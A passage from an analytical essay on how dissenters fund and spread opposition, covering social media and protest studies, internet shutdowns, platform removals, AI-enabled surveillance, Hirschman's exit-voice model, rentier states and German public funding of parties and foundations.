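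Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news, and that fear probably did not explain their lack of interest. This is plausible for reading, which carried little risk, but fear could still explain why they did not want to protest. The result supports Friedman's claim that a campaign needs money before it has supporters, since the newsletters and rewards were in effect a small campaign budget. Word of mouth was a weak substitute. A student whose roommate had read about a censored event was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

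### A social network and the Russian protests

Coordination has become much easier, and some of the best evidence comes from VK, Russia's largest social network. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) studies the first weekend of protests after the disputed December 2011 election. Those protests began the movement that Rosenfeld later surveyed in Moscow.

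Cities with many VK users might have had more protests anyway, for example because they had more young people. To account for this, the study uses the way VK first spread. Pavel Durov launched the network in 2006 after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and he personally approved the first accounts, most of which belonged to students there. Their friends and relatives at home then joined early. A city that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011 than a similar city that sent them a few years earlier or later.

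The original estimate was that 10 percent more VK users made a protest in a city 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 percent. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”* that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. With the correct coordinates, the cities' distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg were almost perfectly correlated, so the method could no longer isolate the effect of VK. They switched to driving distances and estimated that the same increase in users raised the chance of a protest by about 4 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18 percent.

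VK probably increased protest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Cities that had sent more students in Durov's years were more likely to have a protest, even with the corrected straight-line distances, while sending more students in earlier or later years made no clear difference. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the new estimate is about 1.5 to 11 points, and the ordinary correlation between VK use and protest, with the same controls, is only about half a point.

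VK seems to have helped already unhappy people organize. Support for the government was, if anything, higher in cities with more VK users. Activists set up a VK group for almost every city that had a protest, and the network had a larger effect in big cities, where coordinating is harder. Protests were also smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook, presumably because people on different networks could not easily plan together.

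The result about divided users fits poorly with the thesis, which favors many separate providers. Opponents of a government find each other more easily on one network, but its owner can then stop them all. In December 2011, Durov publicly refused a request from the security service to close opposition groups, which he could do because VK was a private company and he ran it. He lost control of it in 2014, and companies linked to Gazprom, the state gas company, took it over in 2021. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in a later chapter also titled *Social media and protest participation*, warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere, because the 2011 protests caught the government unprepared.

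### Mobile phones in Africa

In Africa, phones increased protest only when people had a new reason to be angry. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2019) compared squares of land about 55 kilometers wide within the same country between 1998 and 2012. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in stormier areas. Manacorda and Tesei used this pattern to separate the effect of phones from other differences between places.

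When a country's economic growth fell by 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 percent more in areas with full mobile phone coverage than in areas with none. Phones had no effect in good times or on average over the whole period. The effect was strongest in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media, which suggests that phones partly replaced a free press. *Liberation Technology*, a summary of Manacorda and Tesei's work in Microeconomic Insights, attributes about half of the effect to better information and half to better coordination. Most of these phones could do little more than make calls and send texts, so the estimates may not hold for smartphones.

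### What slow organizing builds

Gathering a crowd is easier than keeping a movement together. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, Tufekci (2017) compares the internet to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes on Mount Everest, which lets inexperienced climbers get very high without the skills they will need if a storm comes. Organizers who spent six months preparing a rally also learned how to make decisions together. Organizers can now draw the same crowd with a hashtag, without gaining that experience.

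Tufekci argues that digitally organized movements often enter a "tactical freeze", in which they cannot change course after their first success. The civil rights movement, by contrast, went from a bus boycott to sit-ins to freedom rides within a decade. Tufekci adds, in a passage quoted in Working Library's *Tactical freeze*, that movements without leaders are hard to buy off but also cannot negotiate. Their size also frightens governments less, because a march organized in a week does not show, as one that took months did, that its organizers can do other difficult things, such as winning an election.

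Tufekci's evidence comes from interviews in Istanbul's Gezi Park, a survey of protesters in Cairo and years of observation, mostly of left-wing movements that distrust leaders on principle. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the freeze comes from technology and how much from ideology, as Tufekci partly acknowledges.

The declining success rate of protest movements is ambiguous evidence for the argument. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, down from 65 percent in the 1990s. Cheap organizing could lower the rate without weakening any movement, because people would attempt more revolutions that had little chance of success. Suppose ten well-prepared movements would have started anyway, and six succeed. If cheap tools allow another twenty to start and four of those succeed, the rate falls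 from 60 to 33 percent while successes rise from six to ten. Governments have also become better at defeating protests, which could explain part of the decline.

Movements can also build an organization after their first big protest. Tufekci accepts this and refuses to call the recent movements failures. Activists in Spain founded the party Podemos in 2014, less than three years after protesters camped in the country's squares. The party won a fifth of the vote in 2015. It refused bank loans and raised money from supporters online.

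Some recent movements have combined digital tools with slow organizing. Serbian students occupied their universities in late 2024, after a station roof collapsed and killed 16 people, and kept protests going for more than a year. They made decisions in long face-to-face assemblies. Teachers went on strike to support the students, and when they lost pay, volunteers built a website that matched the teachers with donors, much as Poland's KOR had supported dismissed workers.

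### The youth protests of 2025

In September 2025, Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms that had not registered with it, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. Young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children who showed off their wealth online. They organized on TikTok, which had registered, and used VPNs, which get around blocks by routing traffic through other countries. On September 8, police killed 19 protesters. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. More than 70 people died in the unrest.

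The protesters then agreed on a leader, which should have been difficult if Tufekci is right. About 7,700 people voted in a poll on a Discord chat server with more than 100,000 members. The winner, former chief justice Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister within days. But the server belonged to Hami Nepal, a charity that had grown out of relief work after the 2015 earthquake, and Karki also needed the agreement of the army and the president. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, which had been organizing since 2022, won the election of March 2026.

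Youth protests in Madagascar over electricity and water cuts ended in October 2025 when an army unit changed sides and its colonel took power. In Morocco, another movement that had formed on Discord won promises of more spending on health and schools. The prime minister stayed in office, and prosecutors charged more than 2,000 people.

These cases suggest that people can now start an uprising, and sometimes bring down a government, with almost no campaign funds. What followed depended on organizations that existed before the protests, such as a party or an army. Cheap communication also did not protect anyone's livelihood. Many of the protesters were students or unemployed and had no job to lose. For people with jobs, posting can be riskier than attending a meeting, because a post under a real name is a permanent record that any employer can search. The Citizens' Council in Yazoo City, by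 contrast, had to pay for a newspaper advertisement to spread its opponents' names.

### Who can switch it off

A free post still depends on a phone, an app, a network, a data center and electricity, and somebody else controls most of these. Few iPhone owners, for example, can install an app except through Apple's App Store. In 2021, Apple and Google removed from their stores an app that told Russians which candidates Navalny's team recommended, after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, at the request of the US attorney general, who said it endangered the agents.

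Identity checks make it harder to use these services anonymously. Many countries require proof of identity to buy a SIM card. Since December 2024, Vietnam has required social media users to verify their accounts with a phone number or identity number before they can post. Romania's register of typewriters served the same purpose.

Governments can also cut internet access. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Conflicts led to 125 of them and protests to 64. Myanmar had the most, with 95, but India, a democracy, had 65. The total includes blocks on single platforms as well as complete blackouts, and better monitoring may explain part of the increase.

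In Iran, protests began in late December 2025 among Tehran shopkeepers, who had their own businesses but were still hurt by a collapsing currency. As the protests spread in January 2026, the authorities imposed what Rosson and Anthonio call one of the country's most comprehensive and prolonged blackouts. A blackout on this scale makes it harder to organize and hides what the security forces are doing. By February 12, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths and was still investigating more than 11,000 other cases.

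Dissenters have ways around a shutdown, though none is reliable. Satellite internet does not need local cables or masts, but governments cut it off 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024. Before Uganda's January 2026 election, when the government again cut internet access, an opposition leader urged supporters to download Bitchat, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. The app works in a crowd but cannot easily carry news between cities.

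A shutdown also hurts the government that orders it, because it stops businesses and annoys people who had no interest in politics. In Nepal, it helped start the uprising. Sharing a network with everyone else has therefore given dissenters some protection. Russia has found a way to weaken it. In September 2025, its digital ministry published a list of approved services, including VK, that would keep working while the authorities cut off mobile internet. A government can block everything else for longer if people can still bank and order taxis.

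### When a platform removes someone

When a platform removes particular accounts or posts, the people affected can still publish elsewhere, though those who move to another platform usually lose most of their followers. An internet shutdown silences everyone in an area, including people who support the government, and is easier for outsiders to notice than a removal. The platform company also has its own freedom to choose what it publishes, much like a newspaper that rejects an article.

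A removal matters more when other companies do the same. In January 2021, after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, Twitter and Facebook suspended his accounts. Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. The companies cited incitement to violence, and no law required them to act. Parler was offline for about a month. Trump could afford to start his own network, Truth Social, which opened to the public about a year later. An unknown dissident could not have done that, so rich backers still matter even though publishing is cheap.

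Governments can also use platforms to silence particular critics. In March 2025, after the arrest of Istanbul's mayor led to large protests in Turkey, X said it had received orders to block more than 700 accounts, including those of journalists and students. X objected publicly, but users in Turkey lost access to many accounts. Blocking individual accounts is less disruptive than a shutdown because everyone else's service continues.

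### What AI adds

AI makes producing a message even cheaper. A dissident who writes poorly, or only in a minority language, can now publish fluent text in several languages. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, reporters there used AI-generated news presenters to hide their own identities from the police. AI may also make persuasion cheaper. In a study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, short conversations with chatbots changed people's political opinions. The most persuasive chatbots also tended to make more false statements. The participants had agreed to take part, so a campaigner would still have to get people's attention first. A government can also pay for far more such conversations than its opponents can.

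Monitoring has become much cheaper too. A police officer who spent 15 seconds on each post would need about two years of full-time work to read a million posts of about 75 words each. The cheapest commercial language models in 2025 cost about ten cents per million tokens of input, or roughly 750,000 words, so processing all the posts would cost around ten dollars. Polish printers and publishers had survived partly because nobody had time to watch every state employee. Encryption can still hide private messages, but not the public ones a movement needs to persuade strangers.

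Some governments are already trying this. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to China whose users had sought help with tools for monitoring social media and with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs, a persecuted minority. These requests show what some officials or contractors wanted, but not that the tools worked. The evidence on facial recognition is better. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more of it after unrest, and that places where they had bought more went on to have fewer protests than expected.

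Large crowds still give some protection. In March 2025, Hungary passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. That June, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later announced they would not fine the marchers. Software could have identified many of them, but punishing them all would have hurt the government politically.

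Dissenters who rely on AI also depend on whoever provides it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models in China, Russia or Iran, so dissidents there needed a VPN and often a foreign phone number or bank card. The companies can also close an account or keep a record of what its owner writes. Models that people can download and run themselves are more like typewriters, because the developer cannot take them back. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a downloadable model that avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Within weeks, an American company, Perplexity, had retrained it to answer them and published the new version. A small model that can translate a leaflet runs on an ordinary laptop, but a model as large as DeepSeek's needs expensive specialized chips, which most dissidents would have to rent.

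## Exit and voice when there is only one provider

A dissident whose hosting company refuses to serve them can move to another company or press the first one to reverse its decision. The economist Albert Hirschman named these two responses *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving a firm, organization or country that has got worse, and voice means complaining in order to change it. *Loyalty*, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people stay and complain when they could leave.

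People who depend on a sole provider cannot easily exit, so they must rely on voice. Independent resources may let them use it, but this would not explain why the provider would listen.

Hirschman thought economists undervalued voice, and used Friedman as an example. Friedman wanted parents to have school vouchers so they could express their views directly, by moving their children to another school, instead of through "cumbrous political channels". Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, recalls Hirschman's reply that someone less well trained in economics might naively think "the direct way of expressing views is to express them".

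### When a monopolist wants its critics to leave

Hirschman got the idea for his book from Nigeria's state railway, which kept giving poor service even after trucks began to take its traffic. The customers who cared most about quality, and who were most likely to have complained, switched first. The managers did not worry much about the lost revenue, because the treasury covered the railway's losses. Without the trucks, these customers might have forced the railway to improve. A little competition can therefore help a lazy monopolist by drawing away the customers most likely to demand better service.

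Governments can get rid of troublesome people in the same way. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile. A Colombian law paid former presidents in US dollars if they lived abroad and in the same number of pesos, worth far less, if they stayed at home.

East Germany let an average of 25,000 people emigrate each year between 1962 and 1988, although the Berlin Wall kept most others in. In *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) examined more than 500 randomly selected applications to leave. Applicants who had actively opposed the government were more likely to get permission, as were pensioners, while professionals were less likely. But active opponents were also more likely to face surveillance or prison after they applied. Michel and colleagues interpret the punishment as a way to deter people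 with no interest in politics from protesting just to reach the West.

These files cover only people who had asked to leave, so they cannot show how many critics wanted to stay. They do show that the East German government distinguished between people whose work it needed and people it was glad to lose. It could even make money when they left, because West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners.

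The departure of political activists may weaken an opposition for a long time. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, finds that places with one standard deviation more emigration between 1848 and 1854 had a Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Earlier and later waves of emigration, which had mainly economic causes, had no comparable effect. This contrast is consistent with the loss of politically active people having mattered. But other things could have affected the vote over those eighty years, and the places that revolutionaries fled may also have been those where the authorities had done most to crush local politics.

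### East Germany in 1989

Protests in East Germany grew in 1989 even as many people left, which shows that exit does not always weaken voice. Hungary began to open its border with Austria in May, and tens of thousands of East Germans used this route to reach the West. About 70,000 people marched in Leipzig on October 9, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, pointed out that the events of 1989 contradicted Hirschman's model insofar as it treated exit and voice as rivals. In response, Hirschman (1993) revised the model in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. Exit and voice had mostly been alternatives before, but that year both grew and together they brought down the government. The departures were so visible that they alarmed people who had never thought of leaving, some of whom began to speak out.

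In Leipzig, demonstrators who hoped to emigrate chanted "We want out", while others chanted "We're staying here". The government was used to sending its critics abroad, and activists told Hirschman in 1992 that "We're staying here" could also mean "You won't get rid of us".

Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) tested both of Hirschman's ideas by comparing emigration and protest in East German counties. Protest increased with emigration up to a point and then declined. They argued that when people leave, those who remain learn how widespread the discontent is but also lose friends and colleagues with whom they could have organized, and that this loss matters more once many have gone.

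Discontent could also explain the rise in protest, since people in an especially unhappy county would be more likely both to leave and to protest. The decline in protest at high levels of emigration is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that exit itself affects voice. Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, adds that many specialists had failed to see how vulnerable the government was to a popular revolt.

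### When a government gives in

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's framework into a game between a citizen and a government. The government has just taken a benefit from the citizen, for example by raising a tax. The benefit is worth 1 to each of them. The citizen can leave, complain, or stay and say nothing. If the citizen complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores the complaint. If it ignores the complaint, the citizen then chooses whether to leave.

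The outcome depends on three other numbers. *E* is what leaving is worth to the citizen, where staying and accepting the loss is worth 0. *L* is what the citizen's loyalty is worth to the government, where loyalty means only that the citizen does not leave. *c* is the burden of complaining, from the time it takes to the risk of prison.

| Outcome | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen leaves without complaining | E | 1 |
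| Citizen stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + L |
| Citizen complains, government gives in | 1 − c | L |
| Citizen complains in vain, then leaves | E − c | 1 |
| Citizen complains in vain, then stays | −c | 1 + L |

We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if E is greater than 0. If the citizen would stay, the government gets L by giving in and 1 + L by ignoring the complaint, so it ignores the complaint. If the citizen would leave, the government gets L by giving in and 1 by ignoring the complaint, so it gives in only when L is greater than 1. The citizen anticipates the government's response when deciding whether complaining is worthwhile.

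The following examples keep the cost of complaining at 0.2 and change only the other two numbers.

| | Can leave a state that needs them | Cannot leave a state that needs them | Can leave a state that does not need them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of leaving (E) | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Value of loyalty (L) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Government gets by giving in | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Government gets by ignoring | 1 | 3 | 1 |
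| Citizen gets by complaining | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Citizen gets by leaving at once | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Citizen gets by staying silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Complains and wins | Stays silent | Leaves at once |

Voice works only for a citizen who can leave and whose state needs them. Even then, the citizen will use it only if leaving is worth less than winning. If E, the value of leaving, were 0.9, the citizen would leave without protesting, because a successful protest would bring only 0.8. Clark and colleagues use this to explain why wealthy people in repressive countries often move abroad even when they could have made the government back down.

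Lowering *c*, the cost of complaining, does not help a citizen who cannot leave. If *c* falls from 0.2 to 0.01, the government still gets 3 by ignoring the complaint and 2 by giving in, because its payoffs do not depend on *c*. A free press and a secure salary would both lower *c*, but in this game neither gives the government a reason to respond.

On this account, the East German government had always needed its citizens, and it built the Wall in 1961 to stop them from leaving. Their silence over the next 28 years misled observers into thinking that the government could do without their support. The game works less well for the dissidents whom the government let leave, because Clark and colleagues assume that L, the value a government places on keeping a citizen, is always positive. L is negative for a critic whom the government wants gone, so that critic gains nothing by threatening to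 leave.

People with leverage may not need to use voice. In an extended version of Clark and colleagues' game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit from citizens. If it depends on citizens who can leave, it takes nothing from them, so they have nothing to complain about. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish family that reportedly controlled 40 percent of the country's stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

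### Protest with no way out

Schoppa objects that this game leaves out how people come to act together. Clark and colleagues assume that citizens have already solved that problem or never had it. In Schoppa's view, people are more likely to organize when they cannot escape individually. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can stop drinking it, so a protest that seemed hopeless may suddenly attract everyone. A government that doesn't know how much people will tolerate can also learn from the first protests and retreat before it faces a revolt.

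Schoppa concludes that governments respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and worst in between, when the people most likely to organize can still afford to leave. Schoppa illustrates this claim with schematic curves and calls for experiments to test it. The 1989 protests also don't fit the claim well, since they grew when leaving became possible.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as exit. Clark and colleagues include voting for another party, moving money and working less, so they would count a strike as exit. Most of the Polish workers who founded Solidarity could not easily have emigrated, but they could stop the shipyards. Schoppa accepts that, in a pure conflict over who gets what, an organized group must still be able to threaten to withdraw its support. Being unable to leave may therefore help people organize, but the government must still need something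 from them.

A government may also be cautious because it does not know what citizens can do. In a version of the game where it cannot tell who can leave, it sometimes gives in to people who are bluffing. Better surveillance would make bluffing harder and leave the government with less to learn from early protests.

The game also differs from dissent in that its citizen asks the government to return a benefit, whereas dissidents mostly try to persuade other citizens. Losing one bookkeeper may not harm a government, but it has a reason to respond if the bookkeeper's leaflets persuade 100,000 people to strike or vote for another party. The audience can thus have leverage that the bookkeeper lacks, but persuading them will not help if the government needs nothing from them either.

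### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend much less than others on their citizens' work. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing what its people produce. According to the usual argument, a ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with taxpayers, who can demand a say in return. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid this bargaining, keep taxes low, buy the support of important groups and pay the police. In the game, oil revenue reduces L.

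Statistical studies disagree about how strong the effect is. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, oil matters politically when its revenue goes to the government, as the rentier argument implies.

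Oil revenue does not determine how a ruler treats people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s. This suggests people can have leverage over a ruler who does not need their taxes, as long as they can threaten to overthrow him. It does not show that Omanis were free to criticize the sultan, because Oman still has no legal political parties.

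### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to a rentier state. Such a state would have less reason to represent its citizens, educate them or support human innovation. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they think governments extended rights partly because governments needed workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers.

Even a totalitarian ruler with oil wealth needs people to staff the police and army, and these people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. AI could remove this dependence too. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance have no conscience that could lead them to refuse, and they might let a government stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue but matter less and less.

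Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) call a similar danger the "intelligence curse", after the *resource curse*, the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others. They argue that states and companies invest in people for two reasons: people produce profits and taxes, and they can threaten the power of states and companies. Once AI does the work, the first reason would disappear, and schools, wages and public services would no longer pay for themselves. Companies would lose their reason to hire, and governments would feel pressure to keep taxes on AI low to compete with other countries.

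Suppose that in the game a citizen's loyalty (L) is worth 2 to the government, with 1.2 coming from work and taxes, 0.5 from serving in the security forces or cooperating with them, and 0.3 from a vote. If AI takes over the work and the policing, L falls to 0.3, and a government that used to give in to this citizen will now ignore them, even if they can still leave. Automation could also lower E, because a worker whom nobody wants to hire has less to gain from moving, and surveillance could raise *c*.

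Governments have not reached this point. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied only about 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether government revenue sources begin to resemble those of oil states.

### Why the comparison might fail

A serious objection is that AI differs from oil in ways that could make the problem smaller. An oil field lies under one country, whereas developers can copy a model anywhere they have suitable chips. If many people and firms owned AI, a government would still have to tax them and bargain with them. Taxing AI profits would not give it the control that an oil state has over its wells. Competition could also push down the price of AI, so that nobody earned profits as large as an oil monopoly's.

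But other differences make the problem larger. Producing and guarding oil still takes drivers, engineers and soldiers, and oil eventually runs out, so some oil states try to develop other industries. AI does not run out, and in principle it could replace the people who guard and manage it. If a few companies paid most of the taxes and could move their data centers abroad, the government would have good reason to listen to those companies. In the game, leverage would then shift from citizens to the companies' owners.

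Norway seems to show that citizens can keep control of a state with large resource revenues. Its government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund, and the country remains a democracy. Clark and colleagues attribute this to democratic institutions that were already well established when the oil money arrived. They expect resource revenue to do more to prevent new democracies than to destroy existing ones. Today's democracies would likewise already have parliaments and courts in place when automation arrives. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but they doubt that many countries could match Norway's.

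Norway is only a partial test because about 70 percent of its revenue comes from other sources and it still needs people to work and serve in the army. Kuwait relies on oil for most of its revenue, and most employed citizens work for the state. Its elected parliament nonetheless questioned and removed ministers for much of the period after 1963, so citizens with little economic leverage could still oppose the government. But in May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

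The strongest objection is that votes do not depend on economic usefulness. Retired people produce little and often pay less tax than workers, yet parties compete hard for their support. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when very few people paid income tax. In the earlier example, a single vote was worth only 0.3 to the government. But in a fair election, a large group of voters can decide whether a government stays in office, so their loyalty may be worth far more than 1 even if none of them has a job.

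This objection holds as long as somebody can make a defeated government leave. Courts and election officials may be enough while the army obeys them. When it has not, citizens have usually relied on strikes, mass protests and soldiers who refused to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues are most convincing about these last resorts, because automation could weaken all of them at once. They are less convincing when they suggest that governments would stop caring about voters merely because voters no longer paid for the state.

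### Speaking and making a government listen

Having the resources to speak is different from having the leverage to make a government listen. Sakharov's stipend from the Academy of Sciences helped him keep speaking, but it gave the Soviet government no reason to do what he asked. The Egyptian tax collectors lived on state wages that officials could have stopped, yet they won their raise because the government needed the revenue they collected.

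The same resource can sometimes provide both safety and leverage. A worker with another job offer can criticize an employer more safely and can also threaten to leave. If automation ended most jobs, a guaranteed income could replace the safety of such an offer, but not the threat to stop working. An AI allocator might print every leaflet its critics asked for without being under any pressure to change its policy. Friedman's campaigner would have paper, a hall and a safe living, but could change the system only if the leaflets' readers still had the power to remove the people running it.

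## Public money for opposition parties, foundations and the press

Many democracies now fund their governments' opponents every year, although Friedman doubted that a government could do this, because somebody would have to decide which opponents qualified. Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, funds opposition groups at a higher rate than governing ones. In 2026, each parliamentary group gets €680,902 a month plus €12,297 per member, and opposition groups get an extra 15 percent of the base amount and 10 percent of the per-member amount. An opposition group with 150 members therefore receives about €34 million a year, over €3 million more than a governing group of the same size.

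Only parties that have won seats can get this money, and they must spend it on parliamentary work. Funding campaigns, political education or newspapers means choosing among many more applicants. Governments choose in four main ways, which they often combine.

| Rule | Who in effect decides | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by votes or seats | Voters at past elections | Movements that have not yet won votes |
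| Match private donations | Donors | Causes whose supporters have no money to spare |
| Give citizens vouchers | Citizens, who all have the same amount to give | Causes that few people have heard of |
| Ask officials or experts | The people who judge the applications | Applicants whom the judges distrust |

### How Germany pays its parties

Germany funds parties based on their votes and also matches part of the money they raise from individuals. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht des Statistischen Bundesamtes gemäß § 18 Absatz 2 Satz 4* (2026), a party is due €1.24 for each of its first four million votes in 2026 and €1.02 for each vote after that, counting the latest European, federal and state elections together. It is also due 45 cents for every euro of individual dues and donations, up to €3,300 per person.

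Suppose a party has 10 million votes and collects €20 million from individuals. It receives €1.24 for each of 4 million votes and €1.02 for each of the other 6 million, or €11.08 million. The match adds €9 million, for a total of €20.08 million.

Friedman feared that a fund open to everyone would soon be empty. German law prevents this by capping the total for all parties (€232,370,659 in 2026) and reducing every claim proportionally if together they exceed the cap. If claims exceeded the cap by 10 percent, the party in the example would get about €18.3 million. In 2024, such cuts left every party with less than the official rates, according to the Deutscher Bundestag.

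A party also cannot receive more from the state than it raises itself. This limit is hardest on small parties. One with 400,000 votes, €200,000 in donations and no other income would be due €586,000 under the formula but could receive at most €200,000. In 2014, the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), then a year old, sold gold to its supporters so that the turnover would count as its own income and raise its limit. Parliament closed the loophole the following year.

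The formula mostly avoids the choice that worried Friedman, since no official has to read a party's program. But the parties in parliament write the formula, and they have an interest in paying themselves well and keeping newcomers out. Until the Federal Constitutional Court objected in 1968, they required a party to win 2.5 percent of the vote before it got any money. The threshold in federal elections is now 0.5 percent.

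In 2018, the German parliament raised the cap on state funding for political parties to €190 million. Members of three parties outside the government challenged the increase, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down (*Increase of the “absolute limit” applicable to state funding of political parties*, 2023). The cap for 2023 went back to €187.6 million. Parliament then passed a new law, and the cap for 2024 was €219.2 million, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. Prices had risen in the meantime, but the ruling had not stopped the parties from voting themselves more money.

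The political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued in 1995 that established parties use state money to form a kind of cartel against newcomers. If such a cartel exists in Germany, it did not prevent the AfD, founded in 2013, from coming second in the 2025 federal election.

### A party foundation that has waited since 2018

Each of Germany's established parties has an affiliated foundation that runs seminars, conducts research and awards scholarships. In 2019, these foundations received about €660 million from the federal government, including about €130 million in general grants for political education. Parliament divided the general grants among the foundations in the annual budget, after informal talks between the foundations and members of the budget committee. Parliament gave nothing to the AfD's Desiderius Erasmus Foundation, although the AfD then had the third-largest group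 in parliament.

The AfD sued, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its favor in *State funding of political foundations must be based on a separate act* (2023). The court held that funding political foundations affects competition between parties, so parliament could exclude a foundation only under a separate law with general criteria. Parliament could limit funding to "lasting and significant" political currents and use election results to identify them. The court said that protecting the democratic order could also justify an exclusion, but it did not decide what that would require.

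The law that parliament passed in December 2023 requires a foundation's affiliated party to be in at least its third consecutive term in the Bundestag. A guideline that the funded foundations agreed among themselves in 1998 had required only two successive elections, which the AfD had already managed. The AfD met the new requirement in 2025. In February 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court refused to order back payments for 2019 to 2021 (*State Funding of the Desiderius Erasmus Foundation*, 2025).

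The law also requires foundations to support the democratic order, and the interior ministry decides whether they do. The Bundesregierung's *Stand der Prüfung der Förderfähigkeit der Desiderius-Erasmus-Stiftung nach dem Stiftungsfinanzierungsgesetz* (2026), a reply to questions from the AfD, says the foundation would receive 13.2 percent of the general grants, based on the party's results in the last four federal elections. In June 2026 the ministry was still examining the application and could not say when it would finish. In September, the foundation took legal action against the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, accusing him of perverting the law (Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-nahe Stiftung verklagt Dobrindt wegen Rechtsbeugung* (2026)). In late October, Campact's *Kein Steuergeld für die AfD-Stiftung*, a petition against the funding, still described the decision as open and put the funding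 at €18 million a year.

Campact argues that a democracy should not pay people to spread ideas that endanger it. That is a reasonable position, and a formula based only on votes cannot accommodate it. But Dobrindt, who applies the test, belongs to a party that competes with the AfD for voters. He can withhold the money by not finishing the review, without ever ruling that the foundation is undemocratic. Friedman's campaigner could run into the same problem with a timid official who doesn't answer letters.

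### Parties that reject the constitution

Germany handles parties differently from foundations, because only the Constitutional Court can exclude a party from public funding for its aims. In 2017, the judges declined to ban the neo-Nazi NPD, finding that it wanted to abolish the democratic order but was too weak to succeed. Parliament responded that year by amending the constitution so that such parties could lose their funding even if they posed no real threat. The federal government and both houses of parliament applied for the NPD's exclusion in 2019.

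In January 2024, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court unanimously excluded Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), formerly the NPD, from state funding for six years. The court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024) explains that a party must not only hold anti-democratic opinions but also take significant, planned action toward undermining or abolishing the democratic order. The judges found such action in Die Heimat's organization, its election campaigns and its links with other extremists.

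The ruling had little immediate effect on the budget of Die Heimat, which had already lost its funding because it won only 0.1 percent of the vote in 2021. The exclusion also ends the tax relief on gifts to the party, and that relief has since become more valuable. From 2026, Germany refunds half of a person's party donations, with the refund capped at €1,650, according to PwC's *Up to 1,650 euros in tax benefits for donations to political parties*.

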